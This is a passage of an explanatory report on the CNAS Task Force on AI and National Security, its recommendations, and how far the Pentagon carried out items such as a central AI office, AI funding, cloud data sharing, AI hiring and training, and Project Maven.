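# The CNAS Task Force on AI and National Security: its recommendations and what the Pentagon did

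## What was the task force, and what did it recommend?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security from 2018 to 2023. It brought together former officials, company executives and academics to discuss how the United States should respond to the security problems that artificial intelligence (AI) creates. Its first co-chairs were Robert Work and Andrew Moore. Work had been deputy secretary of defense, the second-ranking civilian post in the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

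The Pentagon was already using AI when the task force began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for Congress, the Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone footage for hostile activity, at first to support the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Three months later, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2018, the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy listed AI among the technologies the United States would need to win future wars.

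### Members and aims

CNAS launched the task force on 15 March 2018. Besides the chairs, CNAS (2018) announced fourteen members, including executives from Cisco and BAE Systems, computer scientists from Duke, Princeton and Tufts, and Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI. Paul Scharre, a CNAS fellow who had helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, was executive director. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was research director, and Gregory Allen, Elsa Kania and Brendan McCord made up the research team.

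Scharre set out the aims that morning in a press briefing, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript* (2018). He wanted the country to keep its lead in AI research, and the federal government to have the contracts, tools and staff to use what American companies were building. He also wanted the government to prepare for malicious uses, such as automated disinformation and homemade drones, and to keep its own uses safe and lawful. The last aim was to help the economy adjust to the changes AI would bring. Work described an 18-month task, but it lasted about five years.

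In August 2021, Sarah Sewall, an executive at the investment firm IQT, joined Work as co-chair, and Martijn Rasser of CNAS became executive director. The roster that CNAS (2021) published had grown to 31 members and no longer included Moore. CNAS lists the task force's dates as 2018 to 2023 on its page for the *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

Some members worked for firms that sell to the Pentagon: BAE Systems in 2018, and Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen in 2021. Amir Husain, whose company SparkCognition was CNAS's partner in the project, told reporters at the launch about the company's work for the Air Force and complained that young companies found it very hard to win defence contracts and security clearances. CNAS went on to recommend faster buying of commercial AI, which would have served some of those involved as well as the Pentagon, though that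 doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Whose advice was it?

The task force may never have issued recommendations of its own. At the launch, a reporter asked what its tangible product would be. Scharre answered that think tank task forces often do not require every member to sign a list of agreed recommendations, and that CNAS had picked a deliberately diverse group to inform CNAS's own research. It was still undecided whether the task force would write anything itself. Work said he hoped it would make recommendations. CNAS lists no task force report on the project's page, and a web search found none.

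The record consists of CNAS publications, some more closely tied to the task force than others. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025) notes that CNAS takes no institutional positions and that its publications reflect only their authors' views, so none represents the center as a whole. Each document's ties to the task force therefore have to be checked individually.

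Of CNAS's publications, *The American AI Century* (2019), the "2019 blueprint", has the best-documented link to the task force. It was published in December 2019 and makes 25 recommendations. Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen wrote it as CNAS staff, and Work's foreword does not name the task force. But at the launch event in January 2020, Scharre thanked the task force's members for contributing to it, and Work described it as a joint report by the task force and the center's technology programme, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). These remarks are much weaker evidence than the members' signatures would be, but this is the only CNAS document to which two of the task force's leaders said the members had contributed.

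The "2018 papers" are three reports that CNAS published in June and July 2018. In the preface to the first, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Work called it the "intellectual vector" for the task force. He wrote about the group's discussions in the future tense, which suggests that the papers were a starting brief for the members and not a product of their debates. The second paper has no list of recommendations and closes with a call for a national strategy. The third, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ends with eleven recommendations. Horowitz, Kania, Allen and Scharre, all on the task force's staff, wrote the third paper.

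The launch remarks are weaker evidence because Work was giving his own opinions on the group's first day. They matter because one of the ten items below, a central AI office in the Pentagon, appears in them but in neither list of recommendations. The document least connected to the task force is CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the "2021 weapons principles". Work was its sole author and published it while he was co-chair, but its introduction does not mention the task force, so it is better described as a co-chair's advice than as the task force's.

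### The recommendations

The eleven recommendations of July 2018 are short, between one and four sentences each. Horowitz and his co-authors asked for:

- a national AI strategy;
- an updated federal research plan, with metrics for carrying it out and a separate plan for national security;
- more money for security research that private companies would not fund;
- a government-wide effort to adopt AI tools quickly, building on Project Maven;
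- more research on AI safety, and "red teams" (testers who play the part of an attacker) to probe systems before use;
- a programme to track AI progress abroad;
- technical education;
- immigration rules that attract AI talent;
- regulations on the collection and use of data;
- protection of American technology from theft and unwanted export;
- American leadership on international norms.

The 2019 blueprint is more specific, with 25 recommendations under seven headings: research, talent, illicit technology transfer, hardware, norms, government readiness, and standards and measurement. It calls for federal AI research spending to reach $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. It puts unclassified federal spending on defence AI research at about $4 billion for fiscal 2020, and the White House's request for civilian AI research at nearly $1 billion, so the target meant roughly a fivefold rise in five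 years. Under government readiness, it recommends hiring reform and training, dedicated funds for agencies to adopt AI, modern computing systems and an official definition of AI.

Most of this advice was for the whole government, and much of it was outside the Pentagon's power. This report leaves out visa caps, subsidies for chip factories and export controls, which were matters for Congress and other departments. It covers the ten items on which the Pentagon could act, alone or with money and authority from Congress.

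| Item | Where the advice appears | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A written strategy with measures of progress | July 2018 paper | A national strategy, and metrics for carrying out research plans |
| 2. A central AI office | Work's launch remarks | An AI "center of excellence" in the Pentagon |
| 3. More money for AI | July 2018 paper; 2019 blueprint | Funds for research that industry neglects; $25 billion a year across government |
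| 4. Shared data and cloud computing | 2019 blueprint | Fewer data centres, more cloud services, data that offices can share |
| 5. Recruiting and keeping experts | 2019 blueprint | Faster hiring, short tours of service, easier returns to government |
| 6. Training users, buyers and leaders | 2019 blueprint | Working knowledge of AI for each of these groups |
| 7. Faster buying of commercial AI | July 2018 paper | Expansion of efforts like Maven, fewer barriers to new technology |
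| 8. Safety research and adversarial testing before use | July 2018 paper | More safety funding, red teams before deployment |
| 9. The weapons principles | 2021 weapons principles | Seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat |
| 10. Leadership on international norms | July 2018 paper; 2019 blueprint | Rules for responsible use, worked out with allies |

The task force's advice was for the whole government, so turning it into a test for one department takes some judgement. For example, the White House could publish a national strategy while the Pentagon did nothing, or the Pentagon could publish its own while the White House did nothing, so item 1 concerns only the Pentagon's strategy. The $25 billion target covers every federal agency, so item 3 tests whether the Pentagon's AI funding grew and whether it reached the neglected research that Horowitz and his co-authors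 had in mind.

Work described the office in item 2 only in conversation, and he took the model from business. He said that at a meeting of two or three hundred chief executives, he had found companies competing for the same few AI specialists. The companies tended to put these people in one central team that served every division. As the divisions built up their own expertise, the team might disappear or keep only the most ambitious projects. Work wanted the Pentagon to have such a centre, and he credited the idea to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense. He also wanted a national AI agency modelled on NASA, but that was a proposal for the president and Congress.

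### The commission, and the people the two bodies shared

A second group was working on the same questions for most of this time. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defence policy. The July 2018 paper had already mentioned a bill by Representative Elise Stefanik to set up such a commission. NSCAI's *Final Report*, delivered in March 2021 and more than 700 pages long, describes its task as making recommendations to the president and Congress.

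NSCAI was an official body with a far larger output, but its agreement with CNAS is hard to treat as confirmation that CNAS was right, because both of the task force's original co-chairs, Work and Moore, sat on the commission. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* and *Final Report* both list Work as vice chair and Moore as a commissioner. A third commissioner, José-Marie Griffiths, joined the task force in August 2021, after the commission had reported. NSCAI's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. AI Today's *From Cold War Strategies to AI Dominance* (2025) describes him as founding chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which Work credited with the idea of a central AI office.

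The commission and the CNAS task force seem to have divided the work between them. Work told the audience in January 2020 that the commission, Scharre's team and the White House interacted a lot. He said the commission had deliberately kept most recommendations out of its November 2019 interim report, while CNAS concentrated on recommendations so that it could start talking with Congress.

When NSCAI reported, Work grouped its advice under leadership, talent, hardware and investment, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. Each has a counterpart in the CNAS material. Work had asked for leadership from the White House, Congress and the Pentagon in 2018, and the other three correspond to sections of the blueprint. The commission sought $32 billion a year for AI research by 2026, a sum of the same order as the one in the CNAS material.

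People also moved between CNAS and the government. Scharre credited Work with founding Project Maven as deputy secretary, so when the staff recommended expanding on Maven in July 2018, they were asking the government to continue a project their own co-chair had started. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who joined the task force in 2021, had directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018 to 2022. Lisa Porter, who also joined in 2021, had testified to Congress on the Pentagon's AI work as deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters*.

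Horowitz moved in the other direction, later becoming director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to a CNAS author note for the second 2018 paper. Anthony Cho, a co-author of that paper, later served on the National Security Council staff, but he worked on international economics there. Rosters and author notes document these moves, but there may have been others.

All this makes agreement weaker evidence. A second panel's request for, say, red teams would be a reason to think the first panel's request was sound if the two had different members and studied the question separately, but when the same people help write both, it mostly shows that they had not changed their minds. The agreement still counts for something, because most of NSCAI's fifteen commissioners had no place on the task force and could have outvoted Work and Moore. Staff moves also make it harder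 to judge whether CNAS influenced the Pentagon. If a former CNAS researcher takes a Pentagon job and then does what CNAS recommended, the Pentagon may have followed the advice or simply hired someone who already held that opinion.

### How the scoring works

This report scores each of the ten recommendations as "carried out", "partly carried out", "not carried out" or "carried out and later reversed", based on evidence up to December 2026. "Carried out" means that the Pentagon, or Congress on its behalf, did in substance what the task force recommended and has kept it in place. "Partly carried out" covers action that fell short of the recommendation, such as a written policy with little sign that anyone applied it.

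Some scores are marked "already under way", which means that the Pentagon or Congress had begun the action before CNAS recommended it. The note doesn't change the score, because advice to finish a job can be good advice, but it does affect how much credit CNAS deserves for foresight. The scores don't measure influence, since the Pentagon can do what a think tank recommends without having read its report.

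One recommendation outside the ten, for example, was that the government should define AI for its own purposes. *The American AI Century*, the blueprint published in December 2019, called this a necessary first step that would help officials set standards and track what departments spent. It said a new White House subcommittee should draw up the definition, which should be "richly descriptive, not pithy".

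Congress had written a definition of AI into law sixteen months earlier, in section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which also created NSCAI. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* dates the bill to April 2018 and the law to 13 August 2018. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) counts five definitions in the passage. The first covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data. Others cover systems that think or act like a human, techniques such as machine learning, and systems that act rationally. The 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing quotes almost the same opening words from two earlier bills, of December 2017.

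In August 2018, CNAS staff discussed the section's instructions to the secretary of defense in *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI*, but the blueprint's passage on defining AI does not mention the section.

The recommendation was reasonable despite the existing definition, which Congress had written only for the purposes of section 238. The same section told the secretary of defense to produce a definition by 13 August 2019. Three months after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service reported that no official US government definition existed, and warned that the lack of one could complicate any assessment of AI funding. It put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investment in fiscal 2020 at $927 million, less than a quarter of the $4 billion for defence AI research in the blueprint. Different ideas of what counts as AI probably explain part of that gap.

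The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, defined AI differently, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans (U.S. Code, 2020). In October 2022, Congress returned to the earlier definition, in section 238(g), for the *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022). The government thus had two legal definitions in use for different purposes, whereas CNAS had asked for one that would serve them all. The recommendation's score is "partly carried out", with the note "already under way".

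## Did the Pentagon create the strategy, central office and funding?

### A written strategy with measures of progress

In July 2018, CNAS staff complained that China had a national AI strategy and the United States did not. They thought writing one would have some value even as a symbol of commitment. The Pentagon has now written three AI strategies, but measuring progress has been harder than writing them.

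The Pentagon finished its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The summary named the JAIC as the lead organisation and promised shared data and tools, better training and attention to safety, but it set no numerical targets. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the Pentagon to include "all characteristics of a comprehensive strategy" in future versions.

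The CDAO, the office that had absorbed the JAIC, released the next version of the strategy in November 2023. It replaced the first AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. GAO was satisfied with how it addressed data, governance, performance and monitoring, and closed the recommendation as implemented.

The Pentagon's own auditors, the DoD Office of Inspector General, were less satisfied because they looked at what had happened since publication. The 2023 strategy required an implementation plan, under which the CDAO and the rest of the department would create performance measures. In November 2024, the auditors were still recommending that the CDAO complete and publish one. According to the office's press release, the Pentagon responded with a "recently approved" plan. The strategy therefore went most of its first year without agreed measures of whether its goals were being met.

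Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the third strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth built the strategy around seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The projects listed in the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* include AI-powered swarms, software agents for managing battles, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to generative AI models.

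In its strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised each project a single accountable leader, "aggressive timelines" and "measurable outcomes". Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the projects and told it to report at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This plan is closer to what CNAS wanted than the 2018 or 2023 strategy was. But the metrics measure speed, so a project could do well by quickly rolling out a tool that its users find useless.

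The score for item 1 is "partly carried out". The Pentagon has written strategies, but it was slow to add measures to the second one and has so far emphasised only one kind of progress in the third.

### Was the Pentagon "AI-ready" by 2025?

NSCAI made a similar request and added a deadline. In its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the government was "a long way from being 'AI-ready'" and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to be ready by 2025.

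According to NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, this meant the Pentagon would need a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster ways of buying, budgeting and overseeing technology. The department would also need new ideas about how to fight with AI, and it should get rid of weapons badly suited to this kind of war. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines the result as a force with basic digital skills and enough infrastructure and software to use AI throughout its training, exercises and operations.

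The definition doesn't specify how much AI is enough. NSCAI left it to the Pentagon to set performance goals by the end of 2021, so anyone judging the outcome has to choose a threshold.

Even so, the Pentagon almost certainly missed the goal. In January 2026, days after the deadline, the Department of War said the seven projects were for "rapidly completing our buildout" of infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent. These are largely the foundations that NSCAI wanted in place by 2025. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also said the department historically under-deployed AI. Michael had a reason to criticise his predecessors, since he was promoting a new programme, but the inspector general had similarly warned under the previous administration that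 the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefit of AI.

The military was using AI by then. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that AI use was confirmed in US operations in Venezuela and Iran. But NSCAI had asked for AI throughout the force, and two operations are weak evidence that this happened.

### A central AI office

When Work called for a "center of excellence" at the launch, he said "we recommended" it before he left the Pentagon in July 2017, according to the transcript that CNAS (2018) published. On 27 June 2018, three months after the launch, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the Pentagon's chief information officer to set up the JAIC.

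The office moved several times after that:

- **2018:** The JAIC reported to the chief information officer, who runs the Pentagon's computing and networks.
- **2021:** Congress put it directly under the deputy secretary, in the defence authorisation act for that fiscal year.
- **2022:** The Pentagon merged it with its data and digital service teams to form the CDAO, which also reported to the deputy secretary.
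- **2025:** Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering on 14 August.

According to GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, NSCAI proposed making the JAIC the Pentagon's central "AI Accelerator" and putting AI delivery teams in every combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in each region or field). It also wanted a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking US intelligence official.

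The 2022 merger created a larger office, the CDAO, but the inspector general found in 2024 that delays in issuing key documents had left its responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. The delays had also caused confusion between the CDAO and the chief information officer, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

Feinberg wanted the 2025 move to unify AI strategy, development and use under one official, and to connect research more closely with operations. But the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls it "an effective demotion" because the office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary.

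Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, instead says in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the realignment sent "strong signals" that AI was now a clear priority. Mapes works for Michael and could hardly say otherwise in public. But Michael kept AI on the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas when he cut the list from 14 to six, and Hegseth gave the CDAO a leading part in the 2026 strategy. The office may have more to do even if it is lower in the hierarchy.

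This history only partly fits Work's expectation that the centre might disappear as divisions gained their own experts. The JAIC did disappear after less than four years, but because the Pentagon folded it into a larger organisation. Michael argued for the current arrangement because the department's innovation offices had become fragmented, with overlapping responsibilities, not because the armed services could now manage alone.

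The other future Work imagined, a centre devoted to "moonshots", is closer to what happened. The seven projects are much like moonshots, and Mapes now oversees them, according to the CDAO's leadership page. But he also oversees the platforms that the whole department uses, so the centre still provides the everyday services that Work thought it might hand over.

Item 2 is scored "carried out". The note "already under way" doesn't strictly apply, because the office Work described was still only a proposal. But the idea came from the Defense Innovation Board, as Work said.

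Work also had a much larger organisational idea, a national AI agency that would have covered medicine, finance and transport as well as defence. He wanted it to combine the strengths of the Pentagon's laboratories and the technology industry, and to settle problems such as who owns the intellectual property when companies work with the government.

By 2021, NSCAI, with Work as vice chair, preferred to coordinate existing agencies from the White House. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposes a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president to write a national technology strategy. The commission also wanted a National Technology Foundation to pay for research, with a budget rising to $20 billion by fiscal 2026. Congress had just passed the National AI Initiative Act, which created something far more modest, a national office to coordinate AI research.

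### Money for AI

The 2019 blueprint argued that the country could afford its target of $25 billion a year. That was less than 19% of the president's unclassified research budget request for fiscal 2020, and well below NASA's inflation-adjusted average of $37.7 billion a year during the Apollo programme. The blueprint recommended that the money rise in stages and go first to risky basic research.

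The $32 billion a year that NSCAI requested covered only civilian research. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, reports that NSCAI also wanted $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. Schmidt and Work thought even the combined $40 billion probably "underplays" what the country needed.

Spending fell far short of both targets. Civilian agencies invested about $3.3 billion in AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. On NSCAI's schedule, it should have been $16 billion by then. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI that year. Together, the two figures come to about $5 billion, a fifth of what CNAS had recommended.

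The trend is harder to establish than the shortfall. The available figures cover different things:

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million | Unclassified Pentagon investment in AI, as the Congressional Research Service counted it |
| 2020 | About $4 billion | Unclassified defence AI research, from a Bloomberg analysis that CNAS used |
| 2021 | About $1.5 billion | Pentagon AI research, as Peterson reports it |
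| 2025 | $1.8 billion | The Pentagon's budget request for AI |
| 2025 | About $3.3 billion | Civilian AI research, as CSIS counts it |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's budget request for autonomy and autonomous systems |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon's AI funding rose or fell between 2020 and 2025. It roughly doubled if the Pentagon was spending $927 million in 2020, but fell by more than half if it was spending $4 billion. Neither comparison is reliable, because analysts have to decide whether to count self-navigating drones or the software inside much larger weapons programmes, and the figures leave out secret projects. The 2026 request is about seven times the 2025 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the request includes the cost of buying drones and uncrewed vessels, which earlier counts of AI research left out.

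The blueprint also warned that agencies with no new money might relabel existing projects as AI. Horowitz and his co-authors had already asked the White House budget office for common measures of AI funding across agencies, and the spread in these figures is a good reason to adopt them.

Comparisons with China are even less reliable. Husain told reporters at the launch that the US government was spending $1.2 billion or $1.3 billion a year on AI while China was spending $150 billion. He seems to have confused annual government spending with the target size of China's whole AI industry, which the July 2018 paper puts at about $150 billion by 2030. The blueprint, by contrast, describes the level of Chinese government spending as unclear.

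Some money went to the kind of research that CNAS expected companies to neglect. In September 2018, two months after the paper, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced a $2 billion campaign to develop new AI methods over several years. The score for item 3 is "partly carried out" because Pentagon funding appears to have grown on the narrower counts and DARPA paid for some long-term work, but the large and sustained increase that CNAS wanted did not happen by 2025.

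### Shared data and cloud computing

The blueprint argued that government agencies could not use AI well while their data sat in scattered, ageing systems. It therefore favoured cloud services, in which an agency rents storage and computing power from a supplier, and cited the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract as a sign of progress.

JEDI turned out to be a poor example. The Pentagon had designed the contract to give one company up to $10 billion of work over ten years, and it chose Microsoft in October 2019, two months before CNAS published the blueprint. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had influenced the decision, and a judge halted work on the contract in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying it no longer met the department's needs.

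Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four companies compete for individual orders, up to a combined limit of $9 billion. The Pentagon got its department-wide cloud contract about three years later than planned, but it no longer depends on one supplier.

In a January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI described a marketplace where Pentagon teams could find shared data, software and trained models, and buy computing from "a pool of vetted cloud providers". The commission had found that the data needed for machine learning was "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded". It wanted a catalogue of the department's data, with access controls, and common technical standards so that existing programmes could connect to the system by 2025 wherever possible.

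Getting offices to share data has been harder than buying cloud services. The Pentagon's 2020 data strategy aimed to make data visible and accessible across the department. More than five years later, Hegseth's strategy contained what Holland & Knight calls "aggressive data-access mandates", which suggests that offices still weren't sharing data freely.

The score for item 4 is "partly carried out", with the note "already under way". The Pentagon had a cloud strategy and had signed the JEDI contract before CNAS made its recommendation.

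### The forecasts behind the advice

CNAS based this advice on a view of AI that is now out of date in some respects. The July 2018 paper was about "narrow" AI, systems that each do one kind of task. It compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which suggested change spread over decades. CNAS also expected each use to need its own data. For example, it wrote that a large store of mobile phone data would be useless for training a system to find objects in satellite images.

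By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, analyse images, prove new mathematical results and work through long tasks with little supervision. Progress has also been much faster than the comparison with electricity suggested. The Atlantic Council counted about eighteen new frontier models (the most capable of their time) from leading laboratories during the eight months its commission on AI worked.

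The change in scale especially affects the advice on money. In December 2019, "The American AI Century: A Blueprint for Action" supported more funding for universities, partly because training one model could cost "tens of thousands of dollars" in computing. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, so even $25 billion a year from the government would have been less than a quarter of that amount. CSIS still argues for public funding, because companies tend to neglect early research whose benefits go mostly to others.

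The July 2018 paper was more accurate about hardware. It predicted that organisations with the most computing power would have an advantage in building advanced systems, and that trained systems would spread more easily than the means to make them. Both have happened. A few rich companies build the leading models, while anyone with suitable computers can download and run slightly weaker ones.

The predictions about China were more specific. When Husain was asked at the launch how far ahead the United States was, he said that Schmidt had put the lead at five years and that he broadly agreed "if current trends continue". He was worried about visa restrictions, low federal spending and China's freedom to collect data on its citizens. If he meant that China would catch up in five years, he was wrong, because in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and no Chinese company had a model to match it. But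 the gap has narrowed, as he predicted. In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind. NSCAI gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States within about a decade, a period that runs until 2031.

Work refused to estimate the lead. He told reporters that the government should act as though the two countries were level, because the technology was available to everyone and the United States would never build a two-decade lead. He expected "fast leaders and fast followers", which fairly describes the competition eight years later. The United States has stayed ahead even though its government spent about a fifth of what CNAS recommended, so the $25 billion was probably not needed to keep the lead so far. But basic research can take decades to produce results, and the harm from neglecting it may not have appeared yet.

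## Did the Pentagon get the people and commercial technology it needed?

CNAS thought the government had too few people who understood AI, and that more money alone would not fix this. Companies were inventing most AI tools, and CNAS wanted the government to adopt them faster. By late 2026, the Pentagon had made much more progress in buying AI than in recruiting people who understood it.

### Recruiting and keeping experts

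In the 2019 blueprint, CNAS described three needs. The government had to attract and keep technical experts. Many national security staff needed training to use AI responsibly. Leaders, policymakers and procurement officials needed to know enough about AI's uses and limits to make sensible decisions. Item 5 covers the experts, and item 6 covers the other two groups.

Rasser and his co-authors wanted hiring rules to suit people who don't plan to spend thirty years at one agency. They recommended:

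- bringing in outside specialists for short "tours of service", as the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of technologists from industry, already did;
- letting agencies rehire former employees without a competition, at any level for which they qualified;
- moving security clearances between agencies more quickly;
- making wider use of the Cyber Excepted Service, a Pentagon personnel system that had halved hiring times;
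- offering scholarships to students who agreed to work for the government afterwards.

NSCAI also proposed two new institutions. One was a US Digital Service Academy, a university whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work. The other was a digital reserve, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year.

Congress created a scholarship programme instead of the university, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. The programme has a similar name, the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it pays for students at existing colleges in return for work at the Pentagon. This is closer to CNAS's idea than to NSCAI's. Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly introduced a bill to create the reserve in 2021, but it did not become law.

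The government acted quickly on rehiring. In June 2021, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal civilian jobs, issued a rule that lets agencies rehire former employees without making them compete for the job, even at a higher grade than the one they left.

The tours of service fared worse. The blueprint called the Defense Digital Service an effort "to emulate", but in spring 2025 almost all of its staff resigned under pressure from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme. The team was by then part of the CDAO, which was also losing leaders. In January 2026, Cameron Stanley became the CDAO's fourth permanent head since 2022.

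The government has since tried other ways to bring in specialists. In June 2025, the Army made four senior technologists, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. The unit resembles a tiny version of NSCAI's reserve, and it creates a conflict of interest because Palantir and OpenAI sell AI to the Pentagon. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists to work across the government for two-year terms. The same month, the Army announced a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI.

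Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also called for more AI hiring, but it is unclear how many people it has brought in. Stanley and James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, described the department's progress at a conference that September. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) gives figures for people using AI tools, not for recruits.

### Finding the experts already there

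The Pentagon may already employ more people with AI skills than its leaders realise. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021), a study by Georgetown University and the research organisation MITRE, concluded that the department had able people but was failing to identify, value or use them. The researchers interviewed 31 people, 21 of them from the Army or Air Force, and analysed federal records on civilian staff in 12 occupations from 2016 to 2020.

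The armed services looked for these people in different ways. Some offices relied on word of mouth, others on degrees or job titles, and one project used machine learning to search personnel files for signs of digital skills.

Gehlhaus and colleagues also used census data and LinkedIn profiles to study the wider national security community. That community employed roughly 3% of the country's technical AI talent and included four of the ten largest employers of computer and information research scientists.

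These figures depend on a broad definition of AI talent, which included electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineers because they could learn AI work with little extra training. The national security community employs many such engineers, but most of them have probably never trained an AI model. The study also had no comparable public records for military personnel. It is therefore stronger evidence that the Pentagon had people it could train in AI than that it had enough AI experts.

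The Pentagon had no official count of its AI workforce to help settle whether it got the people it needed. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who was in that workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The Pentagon had written descriptions of AI work roles, but GAO found that it had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps or set a timeline.

The Pentagon only partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Officials said the auditors had confused defining a workforce with identifying its members, but GAO denied this. In a follow-up study that autumn, Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner (2023) found that the services were still defining and identifying digital talent in different ways. The Army's 49B field should make its AI officers easier to find, but it doesn't cover the other services.

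The government adopted some of the hiring tools CNAS recommended, but the Pentagon lost most of the team CNAS had cited as a model. The Defense Digital Service and the Cyber Excepted Service both existed before the blueprint. Item 5 is therefore marked "partly carried out", with the note "already under way".

### Training users, buyers and leaders

Congress was already working on AI training when CNAS recommended it. Section 256 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 required the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy. The Senate approved the final text on 17 December 2019, the day CNAS published the blueprint.

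The JAIC's 2020 strategy divided the workforce into six groups by their role with AI, from leading and building it to using it at work, and set out different training for each. This covered all three needs in the blueprint. NSCAI wanted to go further by marking certain military posts as requiring knowledge of emerging technology and certifying officers to fill them.

The Pentagon could not easily train each group of people without knowing who belonged to it. In 2021, Gehlhaus and colleagues suggested recording the groups in two-digit codes that the department had already attached to every post but rarely used. The Pentagon still had not solved the problem by GAO's 2023 audit. Congress did more for the government's acquisition staff by requiring AI training for them in October 2022.

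The spread of chatbots then made basic training more urgent. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon team that studied generative AI in 2023 and 2024, asked in its final report for better AI literacy across the force and "plain-language guidance on capabilities and limitations", according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. A year later, the Pentagon gave about three million people access to generative AI tools. Item 6 is also "partly carried out" and "already under way", because the plans cover the right people but there is little evidence of how many received useful training.

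### Project Maven's growth

The July 2018 advice to build on Project Maven was two sentences long. CNAS (2018) wanted faster adoption and also wanted the government to break down "barriers to innovation".

Less than two months earlier, in June 2018, Google had told staff that it would not renew its Maven contract, after thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to the work. CNAS's recommendation addressed barriers inside the government and offered no remedy for a supplier that did not want the work.

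Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies its main software, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

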